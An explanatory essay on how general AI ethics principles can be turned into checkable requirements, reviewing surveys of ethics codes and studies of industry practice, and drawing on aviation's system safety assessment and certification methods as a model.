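# Turning AI ethics principles into practice, and what aviation-style engineering standards can contribute

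## What are AI ethics principles, and what would it mean to apply them?

AI ethics principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or achieve, such as fairness, transparency, privacy or human oversight. Governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups have issued many of them since the mid-2010s, usually in documents called "charters", "codes" or "guidelines". These principles don't include a test for whether a system meets them. A developer who reads that a system must be fair knows the goal, but not what to build, how fair the system must be, or who will check it.

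Civil aviation once faced a similar problem with a single principle, that aircraft must be safe. Over several decades, manufacturers and regulators turned it into detailed requirements, tests, approvals and accident investigations. Some computer scientists have proposed that AI developers borrow from these practices. How much developers could use depends first on what the AI codes contain.

### The published codes

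The most cited survey of AI ethics codes, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental organisations, non-profits and professional societies. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

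Later counts are higher, though they don't all cover the same kinds of document. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch listed 173 guidelines in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), which it no longer maintains. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) analysed 200 documents from 37 countries, nearly two thirds of them published between 2017 and 2019. The largest recent figure comes from *Governance Gaps* (2025) by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, which recorded 734 AI policy instruments up to the end of 2024. That total includes national strategies and government programmes, so it is not comparable with the earlier count of 84. The instruments closest to ethics codes are the 224 recommendations and 81 voluntary commitments, 305 documents in all. Only 24 of the 734 were laws or binding agreements.

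The same principles recur across these documents. Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of their 84 documents into eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in 6. Corrêa and colleagues used a longer list of 17 principles and found much the same most common principles, along with reliability and safety, which appeared in 78% of documents.

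Governments have endorsed similar lists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in 2019: human-centred values, transparency, robustness, accountability and inclusive growth. Forty-seven governments now adhere to them, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies four principles that have carried over into legislation: fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

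There is more agreement on the names of AI ethics principles than on their meaning. Corrêa and colleagues compared two definitions of transparency that look alike at first. One includes audits and a right for individuals to know about the system. Under the other, people should be able to "look under the hood" and get explanations suited to different readers. It includes neither audits nor a right to know, so a company could satisfy it without meeting the first definition. Definitions of fairness also vary. In one code, fairness means that AI creates opportunities for everyone, and in another it means that AI does not unjustly harm anyone.

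Responsibility may be the least settled of the common principles. Jobin and colleagues found that the codes rarely define it, and that different issuers assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. They also found conflicts between principles. Collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, for example, but it is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data. The codes did not make clear which principle should take priority in such a case, or who should enforce the decision.

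### The European guidelines of 2019

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented its influential guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which it defined as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group had received more than 500 comments on a draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

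The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. From these the group derived seven "key requirements". Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, an online library's entry on the document, lists them:

- human oversight, with people keeping the power to decide for themselves
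- safe and technically robust systems
- respect for privacy and sound management of data
- transparency
- fairness, including the absence of discrimination
- the wellbeing of society and the environment
- accountability

In engineering, a requirement is a statement about a particular system that is precise enough for someone to check whether the system meets it. An engineer would therefore hesitate to call these seven headings requirements. They are more specific than the four principles, but they still apply to every AI system. "Transparency", for example, does not qualify until someone specifies what information must reach which person, and when.

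The expert group saw the difficulty and added an assessment list, a set of questions meant to put the seven headings into practice. The list was mainly for developers and deployers, and the Commission planned to try it out with them in summer 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In their think-tank brief *Ethics guidelines for “trustworthy AI”*, Gasparotti and Hoffmann welcomed the list as guidance but wanted concrete examples added. Europe's aviation regulator later adapted the list for its own use.

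### From principle to consequence

Applying a principle takes several more steps. Human oversight is a good example because it comes first on the European list, and 412 of the Igarapé Institute's 734 instruments emphasise accountability and human oversight. In the invented example below, a company sells hospitals a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

1. Principle: humans must be able to oversee the system.
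2. Requirement for this system: the nurse on duty can overrule any ranking within ten seconds, and nurses catch at least 95% of rankings that place a patient dangerously low.
3. Test: thirty nurses who had no part in the design work through a simulated night shift, into which the testers have slipped wrong rankings.
4. Evidence: the testers keep the recordings, the response times, every missed error and the exact version of the software.
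5. Independent decision: a body that gains nothing from the sale examines the evidence, then permits, restricts or refuses use in hospitals.
6. Consequence for failure: if nurses on real wards miss more errors than the requirement allows, hospitals switch the ranking off until the company has found and corrected the cause, and the company answers for the harm.

The second step requires most of the ethical judgement. Someone has to decide how many missed errors are tolerable, because the 95% figure does not follow from the words "human oversight". Patients, nurses and the company might well choose different limits.

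The requirement can also be the wrong one. Suppose the company had promised only an override button. Testers could confirm that the button works. Engineers call this verification, which means checking that a system meets its requirements. But a tired nurse might accept bad rankings without using the button, so the system could pass verification and still fail to meet the principle of real oversight. Engineers look for such problems through validation, which means checking that the requirements are the right ones.

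Standards, certification and conformity assessment support this chain. A standard is a published document, usually from an industry or standards body, that sets out agreed requirements or methods, so that each company does not have to invent its own test for nurses. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. Conformity assessment is the European legal term for checking that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. The check is not always independent, because in some cases the maker does it instead of an outside body.

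Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain their conduct and face consequences if it was inadequate. Ethics codes often use the word more loosely. ITU notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics leaves "accountability" open to interpretation according to context.

Most codes stop at the first step or shortly after it. Corrêa and colleagues classed 96% of their 200 documents as normative, meaning they set out what AI should or should not do, but only 2% offered practical tools for doing it and 4.5% proposed legally binding rules. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), an AlgorithmWatch review of more than 160 guidelines, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. These figures are several years old, and legislators have since made some principles binding, but the figures still describe most codes in circulation. The European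 guidelines go further than most because of their assessment list, but the organisation that builds or uses the system answers the questions itself, and the guidelines set no penalty for a bad answer. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt addressed this gap between principle and practice in a well-known 2019 critique.

Tests exist for some principles. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) collected 791 measures from work on AI ethics and sorted them under the same eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues used. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. The other seven principles together accounted for about a tenth. They include non-maleficence and responsibility, although each of these appears in 60 of the 84 codes. Safety engineers have tests that a collection of ethics measures might miss, so the shortage for non-maleficence may be less severe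 than it looks. Such tests are less likely to make up for the shortage for responsibility, because a test of software cannot establish who will answer for it.

Developers have also begun to write principles into the instructions they give AI systems. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files that configure AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software with some independence, and found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of them. Unlike a general charter, each file applies to a particular system, but its statements can still be vague. A tester could check whether an agent waits for human approval before changing a live database, but "respect privacy" would be as vague in a configuration file as it is in a charter. Even when an instruction is specific, someone still has to check whether the agent follows it.

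### Shneiderman's proposal

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried to supply the missing steps in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020). The paper makes 15 recommendations, five for each of three levels: engineering teams, the organisations that employ them, and the wider industry. He had explained these levels in an earlier paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), arguing that sound technical practice makes systems reliable, good management creates a culture of safety, and independent oversight gives outsiders grounds for trust.

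| Level | Recommendations | Models from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Audit trails; workflows suited to machine learning; verification and validation testing; bias testing; interfaces that explain decisions | Flight data recorders; benchmark tests for certification |
| Organisations | Commitment from leaders; hiring and training for safety; reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System |
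| Industry | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance; scrutiny by civil society groups; work by professional bodies and research institutes | The US Federal Aviation Administration, as one regulator among several |

The flight data recorder is the idea taken most directly from aviation. It continuously records a flight so that investigators can reconstruct what happened before a crash. Shneiderman wants the same for robots and AI systems. According to Research Features, a magazine that profiles research, the record would also show who designed, coded, tested and revised the system, and when. Near-miss reporting helps an organisation find and correct errors that almost caused harm before they cause any.

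The remaining recommendations owe more to other fields than to aviation. The proposal takes its model for internal review boards from hospitals, for external audits from finance, and for insurers who refuse to cover anyone who ignores the rules from the building trade. Aviation also provides a cautionary example in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Shneiderman's earlier paper counts among the disasters of excessive automation.

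The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group that includes the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA. Its members agreed early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their safety data, so analysts could look for hazards across the whole industry before they caused accidents. Doing the same in AI would go further than putting a recorder in every robot, because developers would have to share data about their failures with rivals.

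Shneiderman does not present the 15 recommendations as proven. According to Research Features, each still needs research and testing to validate it, no industry is likely to adopt all of them, and wide adoption would take decades. Part of the difficulty is how companies assemble AI systems. A team can test a component thoroughly, but a complete product such as a self-driving car combines chips, software tools, training data and online services from many suppliers. Any of these may change from one day to the next, so earlier test results may not fully apply to the current system.

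The recommendations are also stronger on testing, records and oversight than on turning a principle into a requirement. A team that follows the advice on bias testing will learn how differently its system treats two groups of people, but someone must still decide how large a difference is too large. Under Shneiderman's scheme, the standards groups he urges companies to join, or regulators, would presumably decide this, but the 15 recommendations include no method for doing so.

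## Do written principles change what developers do?

Medicine is the usual precedent for governing a field by written principles. For decades doctors and hospitals have worked with four: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European expert group's four principles for AI closely resemble these, which made the AI codes more credible. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that the resemblance is misleading, because principles work in medicine with the support of strong institutions, and AI development lacks four of those supports: common aims and a duty to the people served, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

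AI development has changed a good deal since 2019, so each of the four points needs checking again. The best source for this is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in companies.

### Four differences from medicine

Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they owe patients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in their best interests. Private AI companies and their employees owe that duty mainly to shareholders. An AI system also often has no equivalent of the patient. For example, a bank, its software supplier and a loan applicant may all want different things from the program that scores the loan. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions in AI are a competition between interests, whereas in medicine they are closer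 to cooperation. Hospitals face commercial pressure too, but they work under strict rules that protect the patient.

There is little sign that this has changed. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Developers do write some ethical rules, but *Ethics by Configuration*, the study of instruction files for coding agents, found that the ethics-related statements in those files mostly concerned developers, project maintainers and other contributors. Almost all the statements on transparency told the agent to report to developers and maintainers, although users of the finished software might need explanations too. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the profit motive, because researchers have concentrated on commercial firms and know less about organisations with a strong social purpose, as *Beyond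 the principle-practice gap* (2026) points out.

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it revised its norms after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history. Many never see the people their systems affect, and investigators can rarely trace a harm to one person's decision.

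In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, ethics work usually depended on individual enthusiasts, but studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and some staff whose performance targets include good documentation. The specialists remain few, and their jobs are often insecure. An occupation seems to be forming inside companies, but it has no equivalent of the medical boards that can tell doctors what their profession expects.

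Doctors seldom have to reason directly from a principle, because ethics committees, hospital policies and past cases have already turned the principles into working rules. In 2019, AI had design methods for bringing values and affected people into a project, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements derived from it. People who all accept "fairness" may reject a particular test of it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

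The supply of tools has improved more than anything else on Mittelstadt's list. Microsoft, IBM and Google have all released software for examining how models treat different groups. Few practitioners knew such toolkits before 2022, but many now use them. However, more than 100 of the 161 studies found guidance and tools too abstract for real projects, and only 19 proposed something designed for a particular application, field or stage of development. Some practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then defended the model with the results they liked. Mittelstadt also asked for proven methods, but there is still little proof, as only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments.

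Doctors are accountable for negligence because they can lose their licence and injured patients can sue them. In 2019, software developers in most countries needed no licence. The two largest professional associations in computing, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, could only expel a member, who could keep working. The European Union has since passed an AI Act with binding obligations, so companies can face legal consequences that they could not in 2019, but the Act does not make AI development a licensed profession.

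### An experiment with a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested what happens when developers read a code of ethics, which these comparisons don't show, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience, and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from online discussions among programmers or from an earlier study, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

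The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. In one dilemma, a developer can take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office to finish the work. Five of the 49 professionals with the code would have taken the data home, as would six of the 56 without it.

Critics of AI ethics often cite this result, but it is easy to overstate. The comparison group had also heard about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the text of a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants said what they would do in an invented company where nobody enforced the code. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. On a dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals given the code chose one particular option, compared with 50% of those not given it, but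 the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' analysis.

Research outside software has produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt reports a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that may explain the difference. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes had an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

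One dilemma in the experiment resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software kept a car's pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Unexpectedly, none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to build such software, while the other students were more likely to be willing. The researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, so the difference may arise because students who follow such news already care more about ethics. Still, the result is a good reason to test whether developers learn more from real failures than from a list of principles.

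### Ethics work inside companies

Ethics staff in technology companies often say they lack the culture and enforcement they need. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI in such companies. The ethics staff's colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, but product launches came first, so a recommendation that would delay one was unlikely to be adopted. Managers rewarded measurable results, and ethics staff struggled to quantify theirs. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they depended on.

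These employees had little authority, so they had to rely on persuasion. Speaking out carried a personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. The interviewers contacted more than 150 people to recruit 25 participants, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The sample may therefore leave out some of the people with the most to tell.

Two small studies suggest why written principles may not change what developers do. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners about their priorities. Of the 22 who put market deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers worked within one technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI. They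 found that practitioners felt the work had little to do with them and resisted it, a more basic problem that clearer checklists would do little to solve.

Newer evidence is more favorable to principles. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues, including Mittelstadt, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management roles about their use of generative AI. Survey respondents reported which of eight responsible practices they had adopted, such as protecting personal data and testing for bias, and what support their employers gave them.

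Respondents whose employers had responsible AI principles had higher odds of reporting each of the eight practices. Their odds were 1.83 times as high for protecting data and 7.06 times as high for taking ethics training. Doubling the odds of a practice less than doubles its chance, especially if the practice is common. Commitment from leaders had a similar association, with odds ratios between 1.94 and 4.42. The largest odds ratio in the study, 14.44, was for the association between written policies and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Only 14% of respondents had done such testing, so this ratio is probably imprecise.

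The survey cannot show that principles caused any of this. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, an employer that cares about ethics may well both publish principles and pay for training. The answers are also self-reported, and Google funded the research. But the interviews suggest how principles could help. Product managers are under pressure to ship quickly, and they can cite a company principle to justify spending time on something else. Interviewees also said that principles achieve little unless leaders back them.

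They also described how ethical questions in a large company end up being no one's responsibility. Earlier research had found that engineers think product managers decide these questions. The product managers looked to their own superiors, or assumed that another team had already given its approval.

In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners found it easier to win money and support for ethics work when they could point to existing or expected regulation. Voluntary principles had a more modest influence, mainly on awareness. Australian practitioners, for example, were aware of AI ethics partly because of their government's published principles. Both findings rest mostly on interviews with practitioners, and only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia.

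### Are principles useless?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls the principles in these codes "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". They are meaningless because a company can define a word such as "sustainability" to suit a product it has already designed, and even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. They are isolated because developers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry with a record of sexism and racism, which a code about products does not address. They are toothless because there is no penalty for breaking them. For example, the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects had no power to stop one. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where every participant agreed that ethics was important but said their development work took no account of it.

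Munn also argues that principles are dangerous because they use up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere. One proposed alternative, broader than ethics codes, is to examine who holds power over AI and work with the people it is most likely to harm. A narrower one is to check the accuracy of particular systems, document their data and audit them, with lawsuits, fines and bans for companies that do harm.

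Yet the codes already contain much of this alternative. Transparency, which Munn recommends, is their most common principle, and many codes also call for audits and accountability. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and that standard often starts from a principle.

Principles have other uses that Munn's argument leaves out. Legislators have drawn on them when writing laws. The IEEE used a discussion document on ethical design as the starting point for several technical standards. Employees can refuse an instruction more easily by quoting the company's own commitments than by appealing to private conscience. Even a vague word like "fairness" can be useful, because it lets a hospital and a bank choose different measures of it, provided that someone makes them state and defend their choice.

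Defenders of principles most often argue that principles were never meant to work alone, so the lack of penalties is a fault in the arrangements around them. This defence is fair when people write principles as a first step towards rules, but too generous when a company offers them as a substitute for rules, as both Munn and Mittelstadt suspect many companies do. Mittelstadt observes that signing a code costs a company nothing and can improve its reputation immediately.

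Calling principles "useless" is still too strong. Munn's claim that they are dangerous depends on how much money they divert, which Munn doesn't estimate, and Munn concludes more from the ACM experiment than it supports. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that principles seem to help people who already have the backing of leaders or the law. There is no good evidence that the text alone changes anyone's decisions in software development.

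### Vagueness, conflict and lack of enforcement

People arguing about principles often conflate three failures that need different remedies. The hospital program that ranks emergency patients could have any of the three.

If the developers have only the words "human oversight" to guide them, the problem is vagueness. They need people who know the wards to turn those words into a requirement that testers can check. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 77% of the workers who responded said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Mittelstadt recommends that researchers study real products case by case, so that earlier decisions can serve as precedents, as they do in medicine. Heavier penalties would not help, because developers can't reliably follow a rule they don't understand.

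Clear requirements can still conflict. Suppose the hospital also promises to show nurses as little personal data as possible, but the nurses need full medical histories to spot a dangerous ranking. Making the two requirements more precise would only make the conflict more obvious. Some measures of fairness also conflict mathematically. Someone with authority has to choose, preferably after hearing from patients and nurses, and explain the choice publicly. Mittelstadt expects such disagreements to continue and sees them as a sign that people are taking the ethics seriously.

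Whether principles are enforced depends on who holds power. Mittelstadt proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with those who build facial recognition for the police, but also wants more attention to employers, who constrain developers' work. The Volkswagen emissions case shows why both matter. The limits were precise and inspectors tested the cars against them, yet the company sold cars with software written to cheat the test. Some of its engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities.

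## How does aviation turn "safe" into checkable requirements?

No aircraft is perfectly safe, so aviation regulators treat safety as a limit on risk. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Society chooses the tolerable level, which can differ for the same aircraft depending on whether an airline or an air force flies it. At the 2022 airline fatality rate, a person who flew every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

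The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) turn the general idea of safety into requirements that engineers can check. A short legal rule states what a design must achieve, official guidance attaches numbers to it, and industry standards describe how to do the work.

In an invented example, a manufacturer is designing a large airliner. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, raises or lowers the aircraft's nose. Two computers, each with its own motor, can move the elevator, and either one is enough to control the aircraft.

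### The legal rule

Most systems on a large US airliner have to comply with section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. An early version, which still appears in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), required designers to make systems that "prevent hazards to the airplane if they malfunction or fail". This is hardly more precise than a principle in an AI ethics code. It doesn't distinguish slight hazards from deadly ones or indicate how much prevention is enough.

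The FAA adopted the basis of today's criteria in 1970 and revised them in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule now depends on failure conditions. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people in it, so "the pilots can no longer control the elevator" is a failure condition, whereas a burnt-out motor is only a possible cause of one. The worse the condition, the rarer it must be:

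- A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it.
- A hazardous one must be "extremely remote".
- A major one must be "remote".

The ban on single failures applies no matter how unlikely the failure is. The manufacturer could not control the elevator through one valve and argue that such valves almost never break. The FAA allows an exception only if the manufacturer persuades it, without using probabilities, that any experienced person would agree the failure will not happen.

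The rule also covers undetected failures, warnings to the crew and compulsory maintenance. EASA's rule is very similar. Almost all the organisations that commented on the FAA's draft asked the agency to bring it closer to EASA's text, because manufacturers selling in both markets would otherwise have to meet two sets of requirements for the same design.

The law defines its three terms in words. "Extremely improbable", for example, means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the numbers. It is an advisory circular, a document that describes an acceptable way to comply with a rule. It is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way.

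### Finding and grading the failures

Before settling the details of a design, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. For the elevator, they would consider losing control of it, having it move without a command, having it respond too slowly, and getting a false warning that one of the computers has failed.

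At this stage the engineers don't need to know how the equipment will work inside. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are easy to summarise: it can give false alerts, give misleading information, or stop predicting windshear.

Engineers then grade each failure condition by its worst effects. They have to consider the phase of flight, the weather, and whether the crew would notice the problem in time. They also have to consider combinations of failures, since several minor ones can be catastrophic together. The grading relies on experience and judgement, so the FAA advises manufacturers to discuss it with the authority early.

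| Severity | Typical effects | Permitted likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
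| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

These definitions contain ethical decisions. "Multiple" deaths means two or more, so a failure that would kill one passenger can count as hazardous, with a limit a hundred times less strict than for a failure that would kill two. People could reasonably object to that line, but they can see where it is, and engineers can tell which side of it a failure falls on. A general instruction to avoid harm would not let them do that.

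Each limit applies to the average rate across the whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the condition would occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The limits are approximate because engineers seldom know the failure rates of components precisely. For a catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the stated limit. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a rate for minor conditions.

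In the example, losing control of the elevator would prevent a safe landing, so the engineers grade it as catastrophic. The resulting requirement is that it must not happen more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA's account, Britain's civil aviation authority worked it out in the 1960s and afterwards from three rough assumptions:

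1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶.
2. About 10% of them resulted from the aircraft's systems, as opposed to other causes. Severe accidents due to systems should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷.
3. An aircraft had no more than about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions in its systems. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ for each.

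The Concorde standard had limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions, which meant adding up every hazard on an aircraft. This proved too laborious, so the authority added the third step, a fixed share for each condition, which let engineers work on one at a time. The FAA adopted much the same figures in 1982 and has kept them since.

The first two assumptions describe the accident record of the time, so the calculation's ceiling was based on the existing risk from aircraft systems, not on what risk passengers would accept. The third is a guess about aircraft design. If a modern airliner had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times what the British authority intended.

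A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million flight hours. A condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about a 6% chance of occurring during the life of that fleet, which fits the legal definition reasonably well. But 100 such conditions would together cause about six catastrophic failures on average. The FAA defends the figures on the grounds that aircraft designed with them, together with the ban on single failures and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat them as targets for the accident rate.

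An AI regulator could learn from how the British authority set the number without a perfect theory of acceptable risk. The authority stated its assumptions and divided the total into shares that engineers could work with, and later authorities checked the result against experience. This approach depended on having an accident rate to start from.

### System safety assessment

The manufacturer next has to find a design that meets the limit, then show that the finished aircraft meets it. Most manufacturers use two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development process, including how to validate requirements and verify that the design meets them. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety analysis.

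Engineers usually draw the process as a V. On the left side they work down from the whole aircraft to its systems and components, assessing the proposed design at each level. On the right side they work back up, checking the finished components, then the systems, then the whole aircraft. Finding a bad requirement on the left side costs much less than finding it after the aircraft is built.

Engineers rely heavily on two kinds of analysis. In fault tree analysis, they start from a failure condition, such as losing control of the elevator, and work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from a component and work forwards, asking how it could fail and what would follow. Each can reveal problems that the other misses.

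The elevator's fault tree looks simple at first. Suppose each computer, with its motor, fails about once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵. One computer alone would be 10,000 times too unreliable, and would break the ban on single failures too. With two, the pilots lose control only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that both happen in a one-hour flight is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

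This is ten times better than the limit. But the multiplication is valid only if the failure of one computer makes the failure of the other no more likely. Suppose that 1% of failures affect both computers at once, perhaps because they share a power supply or because a leak soaks both of them. The rate of such shared failures is:

10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

The true rate is therefore about 1,000 times what the engineers calculated and 100 times the limit. A third computer would not help if the same leak could reach it. The engineers would have to cut shared failures from 1% of all failures to 0.01% to bring their rate down to 10⁻⁹.

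The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a leak that disables both computers would still break the ban on single failures, however unlikely the leak is. The engineers have to remove the shared cause, for example by moving the computers to different parts of the aircraft and giving them separate power supplies.

Much of a safety assessment is therefore a search for shared causes of failure. Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone to see which systems sit close together. They consider outside events that could damage several systems at once, such as lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could put the same fault into supposedly independent equipment.

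Hidden failures cause a different problem. Suppose the second computer is a backup that gives no warning when it fails. If mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed reaches about 1% just before each check. The chance of losing both computers is then about 10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, again 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, mechanics would have to check the backup about every ten hours.

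Since 2024 the US rule has also limited hidden failures directly. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical and that the hidden failure has no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a pair of failures has a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ but does not comply, because the hidden one has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present.

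How much analysis a failure condition needs depends on its severity. For a minor condition, engineers may need only to review the design and installation. For a major one in a familiar kind of system, a good service record on other aircraft is usually acceptable evidence. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions generally need a detailed study that combines calculation with judgement.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on errors by pilots or mechanics. If specialists conclude that the crew would recognise a warning and could respond without an excessive workload, analysts can assume that the crew will respond correctly. If the specialists are unsure, they may need to test the assumption with pilots in a simulator.

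### Development assurance levels

The calculations above cover equipment that breaks, but not mistakes in its design. If a programmer writes the wrong formula and both elevator computers run the same program, both may give the wrong command at the same moment, even though they are physically separated.

Unlike a motor, which wears out, software fails when flight conditions trigger a mistake nobody has found. Engineers cannot calculate how often that will happen without knowing what the mistake is, and if they knew, they would correct it. They therefore do not assign software a failure probability. The elevator's fault tree includes failure rates for motors, wiring and circuits, but not for the program.

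Engineers can sometimes show that simple equipment is safe by testing every possible case. For a complex system, the FAA accepts that this may be impossible, because engineers cannot identify every state the system could be in, or impractical, because there are too many tests. Ordinary flight testing would also take far too long to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

Manufacturers use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation until there is adequate confidence that the system meets its safety objectives. The more severe the possible effects of a mistake, the more rigorous the work must be. There are five development assurance levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for functions whose failure would have no effect on safety.

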